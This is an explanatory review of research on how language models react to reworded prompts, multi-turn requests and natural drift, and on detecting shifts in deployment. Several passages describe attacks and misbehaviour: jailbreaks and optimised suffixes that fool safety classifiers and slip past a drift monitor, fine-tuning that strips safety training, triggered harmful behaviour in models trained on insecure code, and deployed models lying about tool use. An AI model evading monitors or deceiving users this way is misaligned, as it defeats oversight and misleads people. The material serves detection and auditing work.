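DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored above 95% when given the reworded pieces together, so the rewording must have preserved most of the necessary information. It could have removed some exact details, such as what a function should return for an empty list, but weaker models more likely did worse because they handled the bulleted or less familiar wording badly. The experiment does not separate the effect of the list format from that of the new words, and it did not include misspellings.

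### Conversation: a request in several messages

Every model did worse on average when the prompt arrived in pieces over several turns. The mean loss was 39% across six tasks, which included describing a table in a sentence and summarising about twenty documents. The best models lost about as large a share of their performance as the weakest.

The researchers compared good and bad runs on the same instruction to see whether the models had become less capable or just less consistent. They defined aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still complete the task, but their success varied much more from one conversation to the next.

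Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, did not solve this. Setting it to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 with the original instruction, but in conversation unreliability stayed at around 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero.

When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, GPT-4o averaged 76.6% on the four tasks in the table, up from 59.1% without the repetition. When it received the pieces together at the start, it averaged 90.9%. In both cases a single message contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point gap between these two scores must come from the earlier part of the conversation.

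Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed the missing details, offered a full solution too early and then kept building on it when new information contradicted it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for unfounded assumptions. Splitting the request in two was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

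The experiment does not show how often this happens to real users. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per turn, which may be slower than most people would be. The models also had no warning that more details were coming. Other conditions made the test easier, since the simulated user always supplied everything needed eventually and the conversation stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, so the loss in current assistants may be larger or smaller.

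A task is somewhat harder when it arrives in pieces, because the model has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. But by the last turn it has the same information as in the single-message version, and before then it could wait or ask a question.

### Images with text

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) gave ten models multiple-choice questions about images and videos, using 61 different instructions. For some models, accuracy varied by up to 15% between instructions. The researchers checked a sample of answers by hand, and their software had recorded the intended letter more than 99% of the time, so misread answers explain little of this variation.

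However, several of the instructions change the task. An instruction to act as a careless student who overlooks details cut the average accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro by about half, but a model that follows this instruction should do worse. Another instruction adds the information, useful or misleading, that option A has a 25% chance of being correct. Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that commercial models are more sensitive to phrasing than open ones, but part of that sensitivity comes from following instructions more closely.

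Their tests of poor writing come closer to changing only the wording. Bad grammar, misspellings and capital letters in the instruction lowered the accuracy of the open models but had little effect on the two commercial ones. The commercial models benefited more from being allowed to reason. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about images, GPT-4o scored 53.5% when the instruction asked directly for the answer's letter, compared with an average of 57.8% over all the instructions, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of scores.

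### Agents and the software around them

An agent is a model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions. It runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its context at each step and carries out the actions the model chooses. The harness also controls how much of the history stays in the context.

Laban and Hayashi tested a simple change to what such software feeds the model, though in conversations rather than with autonomous agents. The software repeated all the user's earlier messages with each new one. GPT-4o's average on the four right-or-wrong tasks rose from 59.1% to 65.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 50.4% to 61.8%. Both still scored far lower than when they received all the pieces together at the start.

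Switching harnesses can be a larger change than rewording a prompt, because it can alter which information the model sees at each step. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and a difference in scores between two harnesses does not measure sensitivity to wording.

### Comparing the fields

The size of a loss is informative only alongside what the change did to the task:

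| Field | Change | What happens to the task | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Message in lower case | Stays the same | Advice on home care changes 6.0 points more often |
| Mathematics | Neutral padding | Gets slightly longer | Accuracy changes by at most 1.6 points |
| Mathematics | Irrelevant quantities, in Bangla | Model has to rule them out | Reasoning models lose 14–20 points |
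| Code | Instruction reworded as a list | Stays the same if no detail is lost | Accuracy falls by 6.5 points |
| Code | The same list over several turns | Early messages are incomplete | Accuracy falls by a further 15 points |
| Conversation | Software repeats the earlier messages | Same information, shown again | Accuracy rises by 6–11 points |

Changes that don't alter the task usually have effects of under ten points, which is generally less than the effect of adding decisions or withholding information. Code is a partial exception, since some models lost far more from rewording alone. School mathematics seems the least affected by wording, perhaps because each problem states everything the model needs and has one exact answer.

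Medicine looks fragile partly because the researchers counted every change of advice, including improvements, while most of the other studies compared average accuracy. Many patients' messages also leave real doubt about whether the patient should see a doctor. When a model gives two recommendations almost equal probability, a slight shift can reverse its advice, but the same shift would rarely change its answer to a sum that is easy for it.

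The fields are also hard to rank because the models tested in them differ in age. The medical results come mainly from GPT-4 and Llama 3, while the conversation results include newer models from the first half of 2025. A fair ranking would have to test the same current models in every field and report how many individual answers changed as well as the average score.

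## What happens when users and texts drift after release?

Those experiments tested deliberate changes. After release, new people start using a model, experienced users ask for different things, and editors rewrite the texts it processes. A natural prompt shift is a difference between the prompts real users send and those in a model's training data. Its effects are hard to measure because many things change at once.

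### Real prompts split by time, user and place

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this shift with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. The people in it had free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for sharing their data. The researchers took the first prompt and reply from 479,000 English conversations and split them in three ways:

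- by time, into 12 equal parts that they call months
- by user group, according to when an internet address first appeared and how many prompts it sent per day
- by place, using nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo

In each test, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a base model. For example, one copy learned from prompts sent from Tokyo and their replies, while the other, called the oracle, learned from Californian ones. Both then answered 100 new Californian prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. They tested 192 combinations of training and test data, using Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

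### How MAUVE compares two sets of texts

Their main measure of shift was MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed for comparing machine-written text with human writing. It works as follows:

1. Turn every text into a numerical embedding.
2. Sort the embeddings from both sets into clusters. The shares of each set that fall in each cluster form two distributions, P and Q.
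3. Mix the two distributions in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1.
4. Measure how far P and Q each are from the mixture, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P(j) · log(P(j) / R(j)), where the sum runs over clusters j.
5. For each λ, plot the point with coordinates exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c · KL(P‖R)), where c is a positive constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve.

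If both sets fill the clusters in the same proportions, every divergence is zero and the area is 1. Comparing each set with a mixture avoids the infinite divergences that arise when a cluster contains texts from only one set.

A lower score means less overlap, but the score also depends on c. For two sets with no clusters in common, the formula gives 0.5 when c is 1 and 0.004 when c is 5. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) recommends using the scores only for relative comparisons and accounting for their standard deviations.

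### What does a 73% loss mean?

The table gives averages over the three models. Its last row compares random samples of WildChat prompts, for which the researchers measured shift but not performance.

| Split | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | – | – | – |

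The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the average of the losses in the third column. It is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model lost, not a fall in accuracy, and a model can lose many comparisons by small margins.

Even without drift, two equally good models that tied as often as those in the time splits would each lose about 41% of comparisons. The actual loss rate of 44% is only slightly higher.

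Seegmiller and Preum report that models lose more comparisons as the delay between training and test data grows. In one of their examples, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0–3 lost 53% of comparisons on month 7 and won about 30%. But with 100 prompts per test, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly the same as the variation they found across all 64 time settings. Delay probably has a modest effect, at least within the year or so that WildChat covers.

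### Why do new user groups seem so much worse than new months?

The amount of shift, as measured by MAUVE, does not explain the difference. User groups were slightly more alike than time periods (0.61 versus 0.54), yet models lost twice as often when the user group changed. That gap is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.17, but equal shift would not explain the difference in losses either. Places were far less alike than user groups, yet models lost at almost the same rate when the place changed as when the user group did. The model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on Californian prompts, although that pair's MAUVE score of 0.54 equals the average for time splits.

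The oracle for the time split also differed from the oracles for the other splits. For month 7, the time oracle trained on a sample from months 0–7, while the model it was compared with might train on a sample from months 0–3. Half of the oracle's examples then came from the same months as the other model's, and only an eighth came from the target month. In the other splits, the oracle trained only on the target group, and the other model trained on none of that group's data. A fairer comparison would use a time oracle trained only on the target month. Without it, the results don't show that a change of users does more harm than the passage of time.

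The oracle's advantage in the user-group splits is also surprisingly large. It won about 98% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, although both models started from the same base and each trained on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Better training data in some groups can't explain this, because every group served as both source and target, so better data would have helped the oracle in some tests and hurt it in others.

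Part of the reason may be that the oracle trained on near-copies of the test prompts. The researchers removed exact duplicates and kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but they noticed that heavy users often sent variations of one template, so one variation could have been in the training set and another in the test set. Putting all of each person's prompts in one set or the other would rule this out, but the paper does not say whether this was done.

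Using GPT-4o as the only judge adds uncertainty. A general bias, such as a preference for the first answer shown, should have affected the time splits too, so it cannot easily explain why the other splits were so much worse. But GPT-4o may have counted a small, consistent difference in style as a loss, just as it would a serious error. A loss rate for the random samples would have shown what rate to expect without drift.

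The researchers read 90 pairs to see what had changed in the prompts. Later prompts tended to be longer and give more instructions about format. *Show or Tell?* (2026) similarly reports that users moved from bare requests towards requests with more context. One published example from Paris is in French, even though the study was meant to include only English, so language may explain some of the difference between places.

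### Passages that editors have changed

The documents a model reads can also drift. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) took six sets of reading questions based on Wikipedia and replaced the passages with other versions from the site's edit history. They tested eight models whose training data is public, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They used embeddings to measure how similar each passage was to the closest text from the same article in the model's training corpus.

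The largest reported drop is for OLMo-2-7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model answered 71.1% correctly when the similarity was between 0.9 and 1.0, but only 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2.

Guessing on yes-or-no questions would normally give about 50%. The score could fall so far below that because the researchers had removed the 49% of questions that the model answered correctly without a passage. On the remaining questions, a model that ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answer would score zero. The result suggests that OLMo-2-7B often failed to use heavily altered passages. It might have repeated its earlier answer or replied "unanswerable", which the prompt allowed.

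The 12.5% figure may also rest on very few questions. Wu and colleagues report 2,559 edited BoolQ passages but don't say how many are in each similarity band. Since 12.5% is one in eight, the lowest band could hold as few as eight items. With eight items, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 47%, while with 80 it would run from 7% to 22%. Accuracy probably fell, but it is uncertain by how much. The average drop on BoolQ across all the models was over 30%, so OLMo-2-7B is an extreme case.

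The trend across all the bands is better evidence than the two extremes. In linear fits to the OLMo models' results, BoolQ accuracy falls by about 6.7 points for every 0.1 drop in similarity. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, accuracy falls by about 2.4 points. The general decline persisted when the researchers used other embedding models and when they asked the language models to reason step by step.

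Altered passages could be harder to understand or no longer contain the answer. To check this, the researchers gave doctoral students equal numbers of questions from each similarity band on four of the data sets. Two people answered each question, and a third settled disagreements. Human accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity decreased, which suggests that most passages remained answerable. However, because every band had to supply the same number of questions, the smallest band limited the sample size. The check on the passages themselves was also weaker for BoolQ. On data sets where the answer is a phrase in the text, the researchers could confirm that the phrase was still there, but for BoolQ they inspected passages manually and removed very short ones.

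### Finding who loses accuracy, and why

A small fall in average accuracy can hide a large fall for one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, introduced a method called SHIFT that looks for such groups and for the cause of their losses. Within a subgroup A, it splits the change in average error into two parts:

change in error = E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A] + (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A])

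Z₀ and Z₁ are the model's expected error on a given input before and after the change, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new inputs. The first part is the effect of concept shift, where the same input now leads to more errors. The second is the effect of covariate shift, where the group sends more of the inputs on which the model already made more errors.

Suppose half of a group's questions used to be easy, with a 10% error rate, and half were hard, with a 30% error rate, for an average of 20%. If four fifths of its questions are now hard, the average would be 26% at the old error rates. If the actual average is 31%, covariate shift accounts for 6 points of the increase and concept shift for the other 5.

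SHIFT looks for the affected group and the cause in stages:

1. Choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest rise in error that would matter in practice.
2. Use part of the data to learn a rule that picks out a subgroup with a large rise in error, treating each kind of shift separately.
3. Test on the rest of the data whether that subgroup's error really rose by more than the chosen minimum.
4. If it did, test whether a change in only a few variables could account for the rise, and keep the explanations that the data do not contradict.

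The variables that remain after the last step are possible causes that someone still has to investigate, and a small data set may leave several of them.

Singh and colleagues took a model that predicted readmissions at an academic hospital and applied it at a hospital serving poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this figure differently, and after they corrected it, the test no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift.

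The method can miss real problems. In a simulation with 8,000 records from each setting, it detected a concept shift confined to one subgroup in 56% of trials, though the better of two alternative tests detected it in only 26%. The method is also designed mainly for tables of named variables. The researchers used it to detect falls in accuracy on online comments, but to explain a decline in a chatbot's answers, someone would first have to define variables such as the prompt's language, length or subject.

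### Do large general models drift in the same way?

A general assistant learns from much broader text than a small model tuned on one group's prompts, so it may be less sensitive to a change of users. The closest evidence is an OpenAI study of how often models misbehave, rather than how accurate or useful their answers are. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release.

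Researchers compared GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with its replies to conversations from its own period, under the same test conditions. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the change in conversations alone would have made predictions wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Differences between the test environment and real use mattered more. They seem to be the main reason for the largest error, in which GPT-5.4 used a search tool as a calculator 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7.

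Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a much longer gap, using the same WildChat collection as Seegmiller and Preum. They had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of its conversations, which were two to three years old. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the misbehaviour rates were still, on average, within about three times the rates in current use.

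These results suggest that old conversations remain informative about large models, but a threefold error is not negligible. For example, a misbehaviour might occur once in 10,000 old conversations and three times in 10,000 new ones. The model's average quality could stay the same despite that increase, or it could fall for reasons that these categories do not cover. Prediction errors were also about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tool use, as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so it contains few of the situations in which those failures occur.

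## How can a harmful shift be detected?

Someone who runs a model has to notice a problem while it is happening, usually without knowing which answers are right, whereas researchers who study drift in old conversations can compare one period with another afterward. The operator needs to find out whether the inputs have changed, whether the model or the software around it has changed, and whether the answers have become worse. Checking the inputs and the model takes little effort because nobody has to mark any answers. The quality of the answers matters more, but measuring it directly takes a lot of effort.

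### The cost of marking answers

Suppose a model used to answer 80% of questions correctly and the operator wants to detect a fall to 75%. The operator marks n answers from before the suspected change and n from after it, then tests whether the two accuracies differ. The usual formula for n is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is

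n = 2.80² · (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

That makes about 2,180 marked answers in all. If an expert needs five minutes for each, the check takes about 180 hours. Detecting smaller falls requires far more answers, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A fall from 80% to 79% requires about 25,600 answers on each side.

An operator who suspects the model rather than its users can save work by giving the same questions to the old and new versions. The comparison then depends only on the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If 10% of questions went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 470 questions would be enough to detect the same five-point fall. This doesn't work when the users have changed, because the new users' questions have no counterpart in the old set.

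Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If an operator ran an independent test at the 5% significance level every week and nothing was wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²).

### Have the inputs changed?

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For text, the operator first turns each prompt into an embedding. Unlike MAUVE, the test gives a yes-or-no decision, at a false-alarm rate the operator chooses.

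A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, uses the standard estimate for m old texts x and n new texts y:

MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mn)

The first two sums leave out the comparison of a text with itself. The function k measures the similarity of two embeddings:

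k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, and σ sets how quickly it falls. MMD² is the average similarity among the old texts, plus the average among the new texts, minus twice the average between old and new. If both groups have an average internal similarity of 0.6 and the average between them is 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If the groups come from the same distribution, the expected value is zero.

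Chance alone will still produce a value somewhat above or below zero. A permutation test shows how large a value chance can produce:

1. Put the old and new texts in one pool.
2. Divide the pool at random into groups of the original sizes and calculate MMD² again.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Report a change if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

To monitor incoming text, an operator can set the threshold in advance by shuffling old texts only, as Leong does.

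With enough text, such a test will detect differences too small to matter. It also can't tell whether a large difference does any harm.

### Does a change in inputs mean worse answers?

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a case where it did not. They tested PathGen-CLIP, which classifies a microscope image by comparing it with two short texts, one describing a tumour and the other normal tissue. The images came from five hospitals. Images from the three hospitals that used the same type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two hospitals each used a different type.

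By MMD, the images from each new hospital were about 25 times as far from the reference as ordinary batches of reference images were. Their Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times the ordinary level at one hospital and 270 times at the other. The model's performance measure was AUC, the chance that it gives a random tumour image a higher tumour probability than a random normal one. AUC fell by about 0.25 at the hospital with the smaller Mahalanobis distance and rose slightly at the other.

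Guan and Zhou then tried a signal based on the model's confidence, which also needs no correct answers:

confidence index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

Here p is the model's probability of a tumour. A prediction of 0.8 contributes 0.6 to the average, and one of 0.47 contributes 0.06. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where performance collapsed and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other.

The study drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each hospital, but batches from one hospital share the same scanner and staining, so they amount to only two cases. Two cases are enough to show that a large input shift can be harmless, but they are weak evidence for the confidence index, which would also fall if a hospital sent more borderline images. The index also fails when a model is confidently wrong. Leong cites a 2026 study in which small changes in the embeddings ruined the accuracy of safety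 classifiers while their confidence stayed high. A chatbot that writes long answers also has no single p to put into the formula.

### Watching a stream of prompts

Operators would prefer an alarm within minutes to a comparison at the end of the month. Leong tested this kind of fast detection for safety classifiers, models that score incoming text for harmfulness, usually to decide whether to pass it to a chatbot. The four classifiers were DeBERTa and Text-Moderation (86 million parameters each), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and ShieldGemma (9 billion).

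The monitor compares the classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, D is at least 0.35. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without any shift, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

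Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets: harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased, prompts in Singlish (a mixed language spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier. The table gives the average number of shifted prompts that arrived before the alarm went off.

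| Classifier | Paraphrase | Mixed language | Long text | Jailbreaks | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm. Leong counts 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the shift, or the monitor also went off on a matching stream with no shift. The false alarm rate on those unshifted streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa.

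Some of the test texts did not match their labels. GPT-4o had declined to paraphrase many of the harmful prompts, so about 14–20% of the paraphrases that Leong reviewed were refusals. In the mixed-language set, 20–30% were refusals. Removing the paraphrases identified as refusals shortened the delays only slightly, from 38.0 to 37.8 prompts for DeBERTa and from 66.6 to 60.8 for Llama Guard. The long texts had a worse fault. The software cut every text after 1,000 characters, so in 200 of 300 cases the classifier received only the harmless opening.

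A more basic difficulty is that the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones were harmless. A perfect classifier would give the new prompts much higher scores, so the monitor would raise an alarm even though the classifier was making no errors. Leong states that the experiment measures detection of changed scores, not of lost accuracy. A smaller test covered the opposite case, where the classifier had failed, using 22 suffixed prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly passed as safe. Their scores looked like those of harmless text, and DeBERTa's own monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

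Ordinary variety in harmless prompts can also cause false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%. An operator therefore needs reference data with roughly the same mix of domains as real use, and has to update it when that mix changes for harmless reasons.

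Slow shifts are harder to detect than sudden ones. In a simulation where a constant share of prompts was shifted, the monitor detected them 80% of the time only when that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at a share of 4%, after about 930 prompts. But its false alarm rate on mixed traffic was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve this conflict.

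### Has the model changed?

The operator has an advantage here because the prompts can stay the same. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending each prompt to the original and current models and scoring both replies from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. The test compares the two sets of scores and avoids the problem of repeated checks.

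It works like a series of bets that the models differ. The bettor starts with a wealth W of 1, and each prompt multiplies it:

new W = old W · (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The scores of the original and current replies are b and b′. The function φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts to distinguish the two sets of scores. The tolerance ε is the amount of change the auditor will accept. The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce.

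If that distance is no more than ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε) / exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The auditor raises an alarm when W reaches 1/α, or 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ville's inequality guarantees that a bettor with no expected gain has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. This limit holds no matter how often the auditor checks W or when the test stops.

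If the models differ by φ(b) − φ(b′) = 0.1 on every prompt, the wealth W passes 20 after 32 prompts with no tolerance and after 67 with a tolerance of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1, W slowly shrinks and the test raises no alarm.

Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, producing ten altered versions of each. With ε at zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect the more distant ones. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself.

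They also used the test to check whether a model's translations had changed by more than a change of prompt would explain. They set ε to the distance between Llama 3's translations with and without solved examples in the prompt, then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a better translator. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

The audit used a few hundred prompts, far fewer than the 1,090 answers per side in the earlier calculation, but its task was easier. A toxicity score between 0 and 1 gives more information than a right-or-wrong mark, and some of the changes were large. The audit also requires an automatic score for the behaviour being tested, and nobody has a reliable one for deception.

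An audit can miss changes that appear only under rare prompts, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an audit with ordinary prompts would probably find no problem in the models trained partly on insecure code, so the auditor has to include cues that might trigger the harmful behavior.

### Is an API serving the model it names?

Customers usually reach a model through an API, which returns replies without showing which model wrote them. The provider could replace the model, compress it to save money or change its settings. Richter and colleagues review two technical safeguards. Mathematical proofs that a reply came from a particular model take too much computation for large models. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, doesn't help an outside auditor, because the provider could add the same pattern to a different model's replies.

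The remaining method is statistical comparison. For an open-weight model, a customer can send the same prompts to the API and to their own copy of the published weights, then test whether the two sets of replies differ. For a closed model, the customer can only compare the API's current replies with its earlier ones. This can show that something has changed since the earlier replies, but not that the API was serving the named model at that time.

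A difference does not prove a substitution either. In the toxicity tests, changing only Llama 3's sampling settings produced a distance of 0.0038. When Richter and colleagues used this value as the tolerance, they still detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. One of these, tuned partly to describe code and detect stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less. But the researchers knew these models' history, so the results do not show how often commercial APIs change without notice.

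### Quality losses that routine tests missed

Anthropic has published two accounts of quality losses in its own products. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) concerns faults in the servers that run Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) concerns the software around the model, mainly in its coding agent.

| Change | Began | Fix or reversal began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
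| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Unlikely tokens given a high probability | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault that could drop the likeliest token | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 9–18 |
| Default reasoning effort lowered | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

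Five of the six were accidents. Lowering the reasoning effort was a deliberate trade of some quality for speed, which Anthropic reversed after complaints.

The routing fault shows why a benchmark can miss a real problem. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if all of those requests had produced wrong answers, a model with 80% accuracy would have fallen only to about 79.4%, and detecting that drop would take some 62,000 marked answers on each side of the comparison. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and at the worst hour 16% were affected. Under the same assumption, the drop could be detected with about 180 answers on each side, but only if the test questions were routed the same way as users' requests. The harm was also uneven, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back there.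 About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message.

Anthropic gives further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer on a benchmark could still be right. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

In 2026 the tests missed the problems for other reasons. The deletion of earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Many staff also used a different version of the product from the public one.

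The instruction to write less most closely resembles the prompt changes in controlled experiments. It told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss in performance. Anthropic then removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The account gives no margin of error, and the largest drop among several evaluations is partly due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the same drop, but they may have answered the same questions.

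None of the 2026 changes affected the API, so an audit of the API would have missed them. A test has to cover the whole product, including its system prompt, its settings and sessions that have been left idle.

### What can complaints show?

In both cases, users noticed a change before Anthropic's evaluations detected it, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Some of the evidence was much more specific. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Counts like these don't require graded answers, but a change in how the agent works doesn't necessarily mean that its work got worse.

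Complaints can have several causes. OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar reports about its own coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large cause, but several smaller problems and gradual changes in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

Users can also become harder to please. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng of 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous replies and can vote that both are bad. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share among new users was also 11.6 points higher than among newcomers a year earlier. The increase persisted when the researchers allowed for the language and difficulty of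 the prompts. Across the whole site, where better models were being added, the share rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%.

Complaints about an unchanged model can rise every month because users' expectations rise and their questions change. Comparing this month's ratings with last month's therefore can't separate these effects from a loss of quality. Gradual rollouts, which Anthropic now plans for risky changes, can avoid this problem if the software assigns users at random to the old or new version. Both groups then have the same expectations and mix of questions, so a difference in their ratings beyond chance points to the new version as the cause. Faults that affect only a few sessions, such as those left idle for an hour, still need a separate comparison.

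## Can a model be made indifferent to wording?

Monitoring can detect changes in a model's answers, but it doesn't stop the model from answering two wordings of the same question differently. Developers can try to prevent this by training the model on many wordings or by correcting its output without changing its weights. Both approaches make answers more consistent, but good wordings still produce much better answers than bad ones. Some methods also train a model to ignore details that should affect its answers.

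### Training on several phrasings

The simplest method is to present each training example in several prompt templates, all with the same correct answer. The model then gains little from learning something that works with only one template.

Sadrieh compared this method with more elaborate ones in a 2026 master's thesis, the source of the earlier figures on how templates and questions interact. He trained four models on 48 data sets and tested them on unfamiliar tasks and templates. He updated every weight of the two small models, Llama-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, but trained only adapters for the two 8-billion-parameter models.

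Qwen3-0.6B's average word-overlap score, out of 100, rose from 52.1 when it was trained with one template per data set to 53.2 with two, 53.8 with three and 54.9 with all of them, about six. Llama-1B improved less evenly, scoring 48.1, 52.7, 49.1 and 54.1 with the same numbers of templates. Choosing one good template was no substitute for using several. The two models shared a best template on only about 30% of the data sets, and Qwen3-0.6B scored higher after training on the templates that had looked worst than on those that had looked best.

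Training on more templates also means more training steps. To check whether the extra steps explained the gains, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained a single-template model for five passes over the data, and it still did worse than models trained on more templates. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on paraphrased questions, with written reasoning, made small models as consistent as much larger ones.

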